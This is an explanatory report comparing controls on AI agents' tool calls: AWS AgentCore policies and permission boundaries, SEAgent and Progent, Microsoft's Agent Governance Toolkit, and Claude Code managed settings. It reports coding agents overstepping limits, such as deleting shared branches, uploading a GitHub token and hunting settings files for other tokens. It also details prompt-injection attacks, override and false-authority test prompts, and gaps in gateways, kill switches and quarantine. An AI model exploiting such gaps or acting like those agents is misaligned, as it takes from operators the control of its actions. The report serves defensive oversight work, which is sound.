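In AWS's tutorial, the refund tool is a small program that AWS runs on request. If the agent's account has permission to run it, the agent can call it directly and refund $2,000. To prevent this, the shop should give that permission to the gateway's account, not the agent's.

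Coding assistants can bypass a gateway easily because they can run commands. AWS warns in its security guidance that such agents can call its services without going through an MCP server, the program that offers them tools. The permissions of the account they use then become the main control. Developers often let an assistant use their own account, with all its permissions. AWS advises assuming that an agent may use any permission it has.

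A security team can limit an account with what AWS calls a permission boundary. The account can do only what its own permissions and the boundary both allow. If a developer gives an assistant a role that can read, write and delete files, but the boundary allows only reading and writing, the assistant can't delete files. The boundary applies however the assistant makes the call, but it is coarser than a gateway rule. It can stop an agent from running the refund program, but it can't allow a $500 refund and block a $2,000 one.

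The MCP servers that AWS operates mark the requests they pass on, so a company can let a developer delete a database but refuse the same deletion when it comes through an agent. If the agent bypasses MCP and calls AWS directly, its request lacks the mark and looks like the developer's own.

### Tests of rule-based permissions

Two research systems, SEAgent and Progent, also check an agent's tool calls against rules. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presented SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control: a central authority sets rules that the controlled programs cannot change. Each agent, tool and database is labeled with its security properties. SEAgent records how information and requests travel between them, and its rules apply to whole paths. A rule can block an action, allow it or refer the decision to the user.

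One of the paper's examples is a smart home where guests may leave messages but only the owner may open the front door. A guest can try to open the door by planting instructions for the owner's agent. Ji and colleagues found that this attack remained practical even when the agent's model was specially trained to resist such instructions. With access rules, the model's resistance matters less, because the software can block a request to open the door even if the model makes it.

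The researchers tested SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two collections of simulated tasks in which an attacker tries to divert an agent. With SEAgent's rules in place, the attack success rate was 0%. That result covered hostile text in tool results, tampered reference documents, untrusted agents, and agents that misuse another agent's greater permissions.

Two other benchmarks measured how much SEAgent interferes with useful work. On API-Bank, where a single agent uses tools, SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection and seldom blocked legitimate actions. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools and relies on a model for planning, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases that required several tools. On an AWS benchmark with several agents and longer conversations, SEAgent raised the rate of achieved goals by up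 to 10.7% and used over 38% less text, with similar running times. The rules may not explain that improvement, since SEAgent also selects which parts of earlier conversations an agent sees.

The 0% figure is strong evidence that rules can stop known kinds of attack without making an agent useless. It is weaker evidence about agents that exceed their job when there is no attacker. Ji and colleagues assume that tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to. An invoice agent that renews a contract because renewal seems helpful would not fit that assumption. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did. An agent may pass every trial while holding a permission it could misuse.

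Progent is closer to AgentCore Policy because it checks each tool call and its inputs against written conditions. It can also narrow an agent's permissions automatically as the work proceeds, but needs approval to widen them. Ji and colleagues credit Progent and similar systems with using fixed rules instead of a second model that an attacker might also fool. But they say most of these systems focus on hostile text in tool results and judge calls one at a time, so they can miss problems that develop over a long conversation or between agents. Ji and colleagues are promoting a rival design, but the two $900 refunds give their criticism some support.

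### Someone has to write the rules

A common objection to rule-based control is that it moves the problem from the agent to the person who writes the rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example. It describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That error is harmless, but a similar one in a prohibition could let a forbidden payment through.

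AWS's reply is that software can check Cedar rules for mistakes. Cedar has no loops and an ordinary Cedar rule keeps no record of earlier requests, so a program can translate the rules into mathematical formulas and prove what they allow. AWS's article on its choice of Cedar gives several examples:

- A rule permits refunds if the customer is in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. No customer can be in both, so the rule never permits anything. The author meant "or".
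- A rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items. It permits every order.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The prohibition wins, so the permission has no effect.

The analysis can also compare old and new versions of a rule. Suppose a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a tighter restriction. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

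These checks are useful, but they can't show whether a rule matches what the company wanted. If someone types 10,000 instead of 1,000, the rule is still consistent, so the analysis won't flag it. Writing rules in ordinary language doesn't solve this problem. AWS offers a model that translates English into Cedar, and the tutorial's example is "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars". A correct translation would have no role condition, because the sentence doesn't mention roles. Test cases like the three in the refund table would expose both errors, if someone who knows the business chooses them.

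Even correct rules tend to become too broad as work changes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. The paper also gives the example of a coding assistant that needs two tools that read data to summarize the open issues in one project. A common type of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach.

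Narrower permissions would help, but an agent's next task may be to repair a program, which requires permission to write. Progent asks for approval before widening access. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that people will examine such requests carefully, and cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and a budget for temporary ones. More powerful permissions would use more of the budget, and the agent would see how much when it planned its work. This is a design for future research, and the researchers say they don't yet know how well it works in practice. Companies would also have more to write, since they would have to specify how much of the budget each permission uses.

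### Harmless permissions that combine

Even a correct refund rule may not prevent a danger that arises from several agents together. Suppose a support agent can edit the notes on customers' accounts, and the refund agent reads those notes before it pays. The support agent can't pay anyone and the refund agent stays below its limit, so a reviewer who looked at each agent separately would probably approve both. But anyone who can influence the support agent's notes may be able to influence refunds.

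Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses such cases. The paper proposes adding a principle of "least autonomy" to the older one of giving each account as few permissions as possible. A company should consider both what an agent can do directly and what it can bring about through the agents it influences. An agent that can't read confidential files may still be able to approve someone else's access to them.

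With Parisel's method, a company can look for risky pairs of agents while it is still designing its systems. Two agents are candidates if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can send each other messages. The method then measures how far apart their resources are in the company's structure. Two resources in different departments have a distance of 0.5, because only the company as a whole contains both. Two resources in the same department have a distance of 0.125, and the distance falls to a quarter of its previous value with each further level they share. The method multiplies the distance by a number from 1 to 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are.

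In the shop, the customer notes belong to the support department and the payment ledger to finance. If the refund agent can read both, and the ledger has a sensitivity multiplier of 1.5, the result is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If the company's threshold is 0.5, the method flags the two agents for review. If both resources were in the same department, the result would be about 0.19 and the pair would pass. The company might respond to a flag by narrowing one agent's permissions or adding an approval step.

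A person again has to choose the threshold. A low one could flag most of the agents in a company that keeps its files in one shared store, and a high one could miss an important pair. Parisel notes that a flagged connection doesn't prove that data flows between two agents or that one can command the other. The paper supports the method with only definitions and an illustrative example, so the method's usefulness in a real company is still unknown.

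Other solutions check requests while the agents are working. SEAgent follows requests from one agent to another, and its 0% result included attacks of this kind. AgentCore's history rules can also follow a chain of agents if the AgentCore components are all in the same AWS account and region and the requests belong to one session. These rules could easily miss the problem with the notes, because the support agent might write a note on Monday and the refund agent might read it on Wednesday in a different session.

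Parkinson and colleagues would forbid certain combinations of properties outright. Their example is an agent that reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive data and can also send information out or make changes. Having one of these properties would multiply the price of further permissions by 1.5, and having two would multiply it by 3. The system would refuse a request that would give an agent all three. An agent couldn't escape the restriction by giving up a permission, because what it had read would still be in its working memory. The researchers acknowledge that their scheme can't track data that passes to an unrelated agent.

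History rules, which can catch a dangerous sequence of actions, are also harder to check for mistakes than a simple limit on refunds, and this weakens AWS's reply about faulty rules. According to InfoQ, a set of rules that uses Dogwood's conditions about earlier events can no longer go through Cedar's automated analysis, which is why AWS built a separate language.

A human reviewer may notice a combination that no rule covers. AWS recommends that a person approve the use of tools that change data or move money, and that the approval step be outside the model's control. But AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that people who must approve everything soon approve by reflex. The shop would probably do better to ask for approval when a refund depends on another agent's note than to ask for every refund.

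## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: rules and a kill switch inside the agent's program

Some tool calls, such as deleting a file on the agent's own computer, never reach a gateway. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks these calls inside the program that runs the agent. It also sorts agents into four privilege levels, called rings, and has an emergency halt that Microsoft calls a kill switch.

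The toolkit is free, open source and still in public preview. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the launch announcement of 2 April 2026, traces the design to operating systems, which have for decades limited what untrusted programs can do. The rings and the kill switch have their own specification, a draft dated 17 May. The newest version listed in Microsoft's *Releases* is 4.1.0, from 9 June.

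### How the toolkit intercepts a tool call

Developers usually build an agent on a framework, which is ready-made software that runs the loop of model requests and tool calls. Frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI let developers attach their own code at certain points, and the toolkit attaches there. When the model requests a tool, the toolkit receives the tool's name and inputs before the framework runs it. The toolkit's policy engine checks them against the company's rules, then allows the call, refuses it or holds it until a person approves. Developers can write the rules in a plain settings file or in one of two policy languages, Rego or Cedar, the latter of which AgentCore also uses.

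According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the toolkit also checks tools that an agent reaches through MCP. It scans each tool's description for hidden instructions before the model reads it and inspects the tool's results before they go back to the model.

By Microsoft's measurement, checking a call against the rules takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says this figure covers only the policy engine. When agents on different machines message each other, the toolkit also verifies signatures, and the total is 5 to 50 milliseconds. That is still short compared with the time a model needs to answer.

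The toolkit checks calls inside the agent's own program, so if the agent can run its own code there, that code may be able to reach a file or service without passing through the toolkit. The online guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* notes that enforcement happens in the Python software around the agent, not in the operating system, and that Microsoft recommends running agents in separate containers, which the operating system keeps apart. Since version 3.6.0, Microsoft has also offered the toolkit as a container that runs beside the agent.

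### Four rings

The rings copy a feature of computer processors, which reserve some instructions for the operating system. A lower number means more privilege. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), the draft specification, assigns agents to rings by a trust score from 0 to 1, which combines an agent's reputation with other factors. The score falls when an agent breaks rules and can recover when it follows them. An agent without a score starts in Ring 3.

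| Ring | What an agent needs | Riskiest actions | Resources | Calls per second (burst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Root | No score is enough; a human engineer must approve the operation | Administrative | Everything; 32 tools at once | 100 (200) |
| 1, Privileged | Score above 0.95, plus consensus | Irreversible | Any network address and file; 16 tools at once | 50 (100) |
| 2, Standard | Score above 0.60 | Reversible | Listed network addresses and assigned folders; 8 tools at once | 20 (40) |
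| 3, Sandbox | Nothing | Read-only | No network, files or new programs; 2 tools at once | 5 (10) |

The numbers are defaults that a company can change. The software records consensus only as true or false, so the company has to decide whose agreement it wants before an agent enters Ring 1.

The burst figure is the number of calls an agent can make all at once. An agent in Ring 3 can make ten calls in rapid succession, but the toolkit refuses the eleventh, and the allowance then refills at five calls a second. These limits slow down an agent stuck in a loop, but an agent can still do a lot of damage within them. An agent in Ring 2 could make 1,240 calls in its first minute by using its burst of 40 and then making 20 calls a second.

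Because privilege is based on past behaviour, an agent that has handled thousands of invoices correctly may still have an excellent trust score when it reads a hostile message and starts following the attacker's instructions. The attacker can then use the privileges of that agent's ring until the score drops. Trust scores are better suited to keeping new or unreliable agents away from dangerous tools than to detecting when a reliable agent starts to misbehave.

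Microsoft presented the rings at launch as a protection against harmful code, but in its notes for version 3.6.0, dated 12 May, it described them as "previously stubs", meaning placeholders, and said they now enforce isolation. A company that adopted the toolkit in April and has not updated it should not rely on the rings.

### Which ring an action requires

Developers describe each action to the toolkit. They state whether it only reads data, whether it is administrative, and whether someone can undo it fully, partly or not at all. The software then works through four steps and stops at the first that applies:

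1. If the action is administrative, it requires Ring 0.
2. If it changes something and nobody can undo it, it requires Ring 1.
3. If it only reads data, it requires Ring 3.
4. Any other action requires Ring 2.

The toolkit compares the result with the agent's own ring and refuses the action if the agent has too little privilege. It refuses every Ring 0 action.

This procedure ranks actions only by how hard they are to reverse, not by how confidential the data is. Reading the payroll requires only Ring 3, the same as reading the canteen menu, so a company needs a separate policy rule to protect the payroll. It also treats partly reversible actions like fully reversible ones. If a developer classifies sending an email as partly reversible because the sender can follow up with a correction, an agent in Ring 2 may send emails.

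### A request to delete the production database

Suppose an agent with a trust score of 0.80 is tidying up a company's servers and asks to delete the production database, which holds the company's live business data. The developers have described the deletion as a non-administrative action that changes data and can't be undone, so it requires Ring 1.

The agent's score is above 0.60 but not above 0.95, so it belongs in Ring 2. The toolkit compares the two rings and refuses the deletion.

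The agent can then ask for temporary elevation to Ring 1. The specification requires a score of at least 0.85 and a statement from a sponsor vouching for the agent. This agent's score is 0.80, so the toolkit refuses again, with or without a sponsor, and gives "insufficient_trust" as the reason. An agent with a score of 0.90 and a sponsor could have entered Ring 1 for five minutes by default, or for up to an hour on request. During that time it could have attempted any irreversible action, because elevation changes the agent's ring rather than approving a single task.

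In the public preview, even that agent would stay in Ring 2. Microsoft's tutorial *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* explains that the preview refuses all requests for elevation and refers users to an enterprise edition. The agent can't get around the refusal by creating another agent, because an agent may not have more privilege than the one that created it. In the tutorial, the new agent starts one ring lower.

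The outcome depends on how the developers described the deletion. If they had marked it as reversible because the company keeps backups, it would have required only Ring 2, and the agent could have gone ahead. But the backup might be a day old, or stored on the server the agent was tidying up. A company that uses the rings should have someone other than the tool's developer review these descriptions, starting with the actions marked as reversible.

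The specification also lists a threshold of 0.70 for "Ring enforcer Ring 1 access", although the access check it describes compares only ring numbers. If the software applied this lower threshold anywhere, an agent with a score of 0.80 would pass. A company can find out whether it does by having a test agent try to delete a worthless database.

### The kill switch

An operator can use the kill switch directly, and other software can trigger it. Each kill needs one of six reasons:

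- an operator's decision
- a departure from the agent's usual behaviour
- persistent violations of the rate limit
- an attempt to use a ring the agent doesn't have
- a quarantine that has lasted too long
- a session that has run past its time limit

Killing an agent can leave a job half done. According to Microsoft's specification, the kill switch should first try to hand unfinished steps to a substitute agent and, if that fails, mark them to be undone. The preview skips the handover and undoes everything. In the tutorial's example, an operator kills an agent that is proposing a code change, running tests and installing the program on a trial server, and the kill switch lists all three steps as rolled back. The operator should still check the server, because the toolkit's record doesn't prove that the server is back in its earlier state.

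The kill switch cannot end the agent's process by itself. It calls a function, known as a callback, that the company's developers must supply. It waits five seconds by default and then records whether it terminated the agent. It records "terminated = false" in three cases:

- The developers never registered a callback.
- The callback did not finish in time.
- The callback failed with an error.

The kill switch adds an entry to its history in all three cases, so the number of recorded kills may be higher than the number of agents that stopped. After a timeout, the process might end a moment later or continue indefinitely, and an operator has to check the process to find out. The specification requires the kill switch to remove the agent from its register after every attempt, including failed ones, so an operator may have to register the agent and its callback again before retrying.

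The first example in Microsoft's tutorial creates a kill switch, registers no callback, and uses it on an agent named "rogue-agent". Microsoft then tells the reader that "the agent is terminated", but under the specification the same code would produce "terminated = false" and a warning in the log. The tutorial also leaves "terminated" out of its list of the fields in a kill record, so developers who learn from it may not know to check that field.

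Version 4.1.0 doesn't resolve the contradiction. Neither its release notes nor those for version 4.0.0, which came out on 1 June, two weeks after the date on the specification, mention a change to the kill switch. Version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five, but the tutorial's installation instructions still use an old package name. Until Microsoft corrects one of the documents, a company should assume that the kill switch stops nothing without a callback. It should also test the kill switch on a harmless agent, in the version it uses, and confirm that the process has ended.

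### Automatic triggers and quarantine

The tutorial ends with a larger example that combines the kill switch with automatic triggers. If the toolkit has rejected more than ten of an agent's calls for exceeding the rate limit, the next call over the limit triggers the kill switch. This example has no callback either, and its code doesn't check later whether an agent should have been stopped. If the process survives, the toolkit accepts the agent's calls again as soon as its allowance refills, which takes a twentieth of a second per call in Ring 2.

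The same example includes a detector for unusual behaviour. Its score is the agent's call rate divided by an expected rate, multiplied by the number of rings the agent is trying to climb, or by one if it isn't trying to climb. At a score of 10 or more, the detector blocks the agent until an operator resets it. The program checks for this block on every call, which makes it firmer than a kill without a callback.

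But with the example's settings, the detector would rarely act. The expected rate is 10 calls a second. Suppose an agent in Ring 2 tries to use Ring 0 at 20 calls a second, the fastest steady rate its limit allows. Its score is 20 ÷ 10 × 2 = 4, which counts as low severity. The agent can't raise its score much by calling faster, because the rate limiter rejects the extra calls before the detector counts them. An agent in Ring 3, limited to five calls a second, scores only 1.5 for the same attempt. A company that copies the example should set a much lower expected rate, based on what its agents normally do.

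Quarantine is meant to be milder than a kill. The specification describes it as temporary isolation, five minutes by default, for an agent that misbehaves or whose connected agents have failed. But Microsoft acknowledges that its reference code "does not enforce quarantine restrictions at runtime", so an agent listed as quarantined can continue to call tools. Developers can prevent this by checking the quarantine list before each call, but an operator who sees an agent marked "quarantined" could easily assume that this check is already in place.

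### Microsoft's red-team test

Microsoft cites a test as evidence for the toolkit. When only written safety instructions protected the agent, 26.67% of forbidden requests succeeded, compared with none with the toolkit's rules in place. In *Securing MCP*, Microsoft gives this result as a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

The test used 60 prompts in four groups of 15. One group contained openly destructive commands, such as deleting a database table. Another tried to override the agent's instructions, and a third used false authority, for example by claiming to come from the chief technology officer. The remaining 15 were legitimate requests, which both methods allowed. The 26.67% is therefore 12 of the 45 forbidden requests.

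The 26.67% figure is probably weak evidence about real models. According to Microsoft's *Comparative Safety Study*, which describes the test, the comparison agent "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt". Its average response time was 0.02 milliseconds, far too short for a language model to read a request and answer it. Microsoft puts the simulation's success rate at about 80% against openly destructive commands and about 30% against attempts to override instructions. At those rates it would have missed about 3 of the destructive commands and 10 or 11 of the override attempts, which already exceeds the reported total of 12. A current model might do much better or worse than 26.67%.

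The toolkit's 0% is more believable but also less surprising. The protected agent could only run read-only database queries and open files in one folder. The forbidden requests asked for actions outside those limits, so the software refused them however persuasively they were worded. The test didn't cover attackers who misuse an allowed action or find a way around the toolkit. The sample is also small. Even if the 45 requests were a random selection of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. Ji and colleagues' tests of SEAgent, which used established collections of attacks, are better evidence that rules of this kind work.

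Rubinlake's independent assessment, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, cites an outside red-team analysis of the code that published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit, while judging its architecture sound on paper. Microsoft closed several authorization bypasses in version 4.0.0, but its release notes don't link those fixes to the 15 findings. Rubinlake found no published example of a company using the toolkit in production, and recommends a limited trial on one non-critical agent.

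### Harmful sequences and missing rules

Microsoft's list of the toolkit's limitations begins with actions that are harmless alone but harmful together. If the rules allow an agent to read a database and to post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent can post the customer list to a public channel, because the toolkit checks each call separately. A cap on the number of calls would not help much, since this leak takes only two. A rule that looks for customer data in outgoing messages might catch the leak if the data has a recognizable form.

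The toolkit also allows every action if nobody has loaded any rules. In Microsoft's example, a developer installs it, connects it to an agent and forgets the rule files, yet the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". In AgentCore, by contrast, a policy engine without rules refuses every action. Microsoft's toolkit does refuse an action when a check breaks down, but it doesn't treat an empty set of rules as a breakdown. Microsoft recommends a strict mode, which denies any action that no rule allows, and provides a command that looks for missing rules and permissive defaults. Companies should use both, ideally with an automatic check that prevents an agent from starting without rules.

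The toolkit also doesn't track the access tokens an agent receives or withdraw them after the task that needed them. If an agent receives a token for the email system, finishes that task and moves on to one that doesn't involve email, an attacker who takes over the agent during the later task can still use the token to read mail.

After an incident, investigators can check whether anyone has altered the toolkit's log. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. But Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about what the log contains. *Securing MCP* says it includes the outcome of each action, whereas the list of limitations says it shows what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, without verifying the result. Investigators who need to know whether a payment went through would have to check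 the payment system.

Rubinlake raises the more practical objection that changing a rule means editing a file, running tests and installing the new version, so security and legal staff depend on developers. The delay could matter during an attack, though it might not for a routine change. With AgentCore, an administrator can forbid a tool within seconds for every agent behind a gateway.

### One set of rules for many agents

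Microsoft addresses AWS's concern about having to audit checks in many places with the Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules that different frameworks can share. Microsoft describes it as a new module of the toolkit and plans to make it the toolkit's policy language in the next version.

A company writes one file that lists its rules and when software should check them. The software can check them at eight points: when the agent starts, when a user's message arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, when the agent gives its final answer, and when it shuts down. At each point, a rule can allow the action, allow it with a warning, refuse it, or refer it to someone else for a decision. It can also remove sensitive text. If the check itself fails, the specification calls for refusing the action.

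Microsoft's example is an email agent that is not allowed to email anyone outside the company. The rule applies before each tool call and checks the recipient's address. If one team builds its agent in Python and another in JavaScript, both can load the same rule file, and both agents will refuse the same message. Security staff then have only one rule to review, but they must still check that both teams have connected it properly.

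The format could also help with harmful sequences of actions. Before each check, the agent's program supplies a snapshot of the situation, which may include earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. A rule could therefore let an agent post a meeting summary in Slack but block the post if the agent has already opened a confidential file. The policy engine has no memory, so if a developer leaves this history out of the snapshot, the rule will treat the agent as though it had read nothing. AWS avoids this weakness because it keeps the session history itself.

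The specification is new, and the example file in Microsoft's announcement is numbered 0.3.1-beta. In August, Microsoft published instructions for using it to limit an agent on Foundry. QCon AI's *From Intent to Enforcement* (2026), the programme entry for a conference talk in mid-December, pairs it with ASSERT, a tool that turns plain-language requirements into tests. These tests could catch some of the rule-writing mistakes that Cedar's automated analysis misses.

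### Packages for coding agents

The toolkit suits coding agents because they do much of their work on a developer's own computer. Version 3.6.0 added a package that checks the tool calls of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Version 4.0.0 added packages for the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Antigravity CLI from Google and the open-source OpenCode. The documentation menu in Microsoft's *Changelog* also lists an extension for VS Code, a popular code editor.

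Version 4.0.0 also lets rules examine commands for databases and for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. Coding agents often use one general tool for every command, so a rule based only on the tool's name must allow all database commands or none. With this addition, a rule could let an agent read a table but not delete it.

Microsoft also offers a check for GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and releases code. The check can block the release of an agent that doesn't meet a company's requirements. It runs on GitHub, so it doesn't depend on any one computer's settings, but it comes too late to prevent a coding agent from deleting a developer's files.

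The packages for Copilot, Claude Code and the other coding agents run on the developer's computer, so a developer who finds the rules inconvenient may be able to remove them. To prevent that, a company needs settings that only its administrators can change.

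## Claude Code and Codex: company rules for coding agents on developers' machines

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can read a project, edit its files and run commands on a developer's computer. Both vendors let administrators impose managed settings, which developers cannot override. The Claude Code rules below follow Anthropic's documentation from late November and early December 2026, and the Codex rules follow OpenAI's documentation from June and July.

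### An agent with a developer's access

A company can give an agent on a server its own account and a few tools, and route every call through a gateway. A coding agent on a laptop normally runs under the developer's account, so it can open any file the developer can, including saved passwords and access keys, and run programs with the developer's rights. Removing all of this access would make the agent useless, because fixing one bug may mean installing a package, starting a database and running tests. The company also has less control over the laptop, since many developers have administrator rights on their own machines.

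Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes several incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. In another example, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to overeager models that went further than their users intended. An agent with its own account and limited permissions would probably have found fewer tokens to try.

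### Which settings and rules win

Claude Code reads settings from several levels. Developers have settings for all their work and can add private settings for one project or options for one session. A project can also have settings that its team shares. Managed settings take precedence over all of these.

Lists of permission rules combine across levels, so developers can add to the company's list but can't remove anything from it, according to Anthropic's guide for administrators. For a few security-related settings, a stricter choice at a lower level also takes effect. For example, a developer can switch off the tool that publishes pages on Anthropic's website, but can't switch it back on after the company has disabled it.

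A permission rule can deny an action, make Claude Code ask the developer first, or allow the action without a prompt. Claude Code checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is narrower. For example, if the company denies every command that starts with "aws", a developer's rule allowing one harmless AWS command has no effect. Cedar's prohibitions in AgentCore work much the same way.

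If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code requires the user's approval for most commands and file changes, but it runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without approval.

Anthropic points out that the program around the model enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt can't change them. A rule that denies a whole tool also hides it from the model, much as AgentCore's gateway does.

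Administrators will usually want two further settings. The first, `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, turns off a mode in which Claude Code skips permission prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage, but by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

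The second, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from developers and projects. This prevents developers from pre-approving commands that the company hasn't considered, but it also discards useful prohibitions. If the payments team had forbidden the agent to edit its database scripts, that rule would stop working until an administrator copied it into the managed settings.

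### Three requests under one managed file

Suppose a company wants to keep passwords and access keys away from the agent. Its developers store them in files named `.env` and in folders named `secrets`. An administrator could write this managed file:

```json
{
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "deny": [
      "Read(.env)",
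      "Read(secrets/**)"
    ],
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The two asterisks cover everything inside a `secrets` folder. "Bash" is the tool that runs commands, and `npm test` starts a project's tests. A developer works in Manual mode and has a personal rule that allows `git push`, the command that sends changes to the shared repository. The developer makes three requests:

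| Request | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Show me the passwords in .env" | Managed deny rule | Claude Code refuses to read the file |
| "Run the tests" | Managed allow rule | The tests run without a prompt |
| "Push my changes" | None, because the personal rule doesn't count | Claude Code asks the developer |

The first refusal also covers common commands for displaying a file, and it prevents Claude Code's main editing tools from changing `.env`. The result in the third case is the same whether the developer wrote the personal rule by hand or created it by clicking "don't ask again".

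The second request could expose passwords, because many test programs load them from `.env` when they start. Claude Code's deny rules apply to its own file tools and to file commands it recognizes, but not to a program that opens the file itself. The tests could therefore print the passwords in an error message, which the model would see.

Anthropic's remedy is a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what the agent's commands can reach. Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox's restrictions, so the test program can't open `.env` either. Tests that need a password would then fail, but the company could give them dummy passwords for a test database, which is also safer. A sandbox can also limit which internet addresses commands can contact, whereas a rule against Claude Code's web-fetching tool affects only that tool.

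The example protects the folder where the developer starts Claude Code and everything below it. If the developer keeps passwords elsewhere, the administrator can write the first rule as `Read(//**/.env)`, which covers the whole disk.

Claude Code mostly fails closed when an administrator makes a mistake in the file. If the file isn't valid JSON, the program refuses to start. If someone misspells the value of `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, Claude Code treats the setting as on. If it can't read the deny list at all, it doesn't apply the allow list either, so the permissions never take effect without the prohibitions. Anthropic says the last two protections need version 2.1.282 or later.

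However, if an administrator sets the file's permissions so that ordinary users can't read it, and no other managed source supplies a policy, sessions start without those rules. The command `/status` shows which managed source is in force, and administrators should run it on one machine before sending the file to the rest.

### Three ways to deliver the rules

An administrator can enter managed settings in Anthropic's web console, send them through the company's device-management system, or save them in a file in a protected system folder. The web console requires a Team or Enterprise plan but no control over the laptop. With the other two methods, the operating system can stop ordinary users from changing the settings.

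| Delivery | Who can tamper with the rules | Sessions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's server | A user of an unmanaged computer, even without administrator rights | Sessions through another cloud provider; Cowork; some automated jobs |
| Device management | Someone with administrator rights on the computer | Sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines; Cowork in a virtual machine |
| Protected file | Someone with administrator rights on the computer | The same as device management |

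Anthropic describes server delivery of the rules as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Claude Code fetches the rules and enforces them on a computer that the company may not control. Device management is stronger, and it can restore the settings on a schedule if a local administrator changes them. On Windows, the settings can also be stored in a registry location that ordinary users can write to, which Anthropic advises treating as a convenience, not as enforcement.

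Which company rules reach a session depends on where it runs and how the developer signs in. A developer who reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock doesn't receive rules from Anthropic's console, although the company can run its own gateway to deliver them. Cowork, a feature of Claude's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, doesn't fetch the console's rules either. On a laptop, Cowork normally reads the device's policy, but a remote session has no device policy to read.

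An automated job that tests code every night may sign in with a key from Anthropic's developer console. That key belongs to a separate organization from the company's Team or Enterprise account, so the rules set in that account don't apply to the job. The simplest fix is to put the rules in a managed file on the machine that runs the job. A file on a developer's laptop doesn't apply to sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines, so a company whose developers use both needs to deliver its rules through the account as well as by file.

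Even if a company uses all three methods, Claude Code by default picks one source and ignores most of what the others contain. The order of priority is Anthropic's server, then device management, then the file. Suppose a company has sent its ban on reading passwords through device management, and someone later uses the web console to add a welcome message for developers. Because the server now supplies a setting, Claude Code uses the server's settings and drops the ban. It shows no warning, though `/status` lists the skipped source.

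In version 2.1.242 or later, administrators can avoid this by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to "merge" in the highest-ranked source they use, which combines the lists. A company that relies on several sources should turn this on, provided administrators control all of them, because merging also adds allow rules from the lower-ranked sources.

Anthropic's page on managed settings says Enterprise customers can use the console to give different groups different rules, but its page on server delivery says this isn't yet possible. Either way, a company can use device management to send each group a different profile.

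### How fast a new prohibition reaches a running session

Claude Code fetches rules from Anthropic's server at startup and then hourly. If an administrator adds a prohibition at 14:10, a developer who opens a session at 14:15 should get it almost immediately, but a session that last checked at 14:05 won't get it until 15:05. The new rule then applies from the agent's next tool call, without a restart.

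Settings that make Claude Code run a command on the developer's computer take longer to apply because they need the developer's approval in an interactive session. A plain deny rule doesn't need approval, so an administrator in a hurry can send it alone and add any new scripts later. A few settings, including the default model, take effect only at the next launch.

A laptop that can't reach Anthropic's server keeps the rules it last received. If it has never received any, Claude Code normally starts with only the rules on the device. An administrator can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make Claude Code exit if it can't fetch fresh rules at startup, but then nobody can start Claude Code during an outage of Anthropic's server. Even with this setting, a session already running continues under its old rules if the hourly check fails.

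Managed settings are too slow to be a company's only emergency halt. An administrator could deny every tool with a single asterisk, leaving the model able to do little but write text. However, running sessions might take an hour to receive that rule, compared with a few seconds for a rule change at an AgentCore gateway. Requiring a newer version of Claude Code doesn't help, because it stops old versions from starting but doesn't end open sessions.

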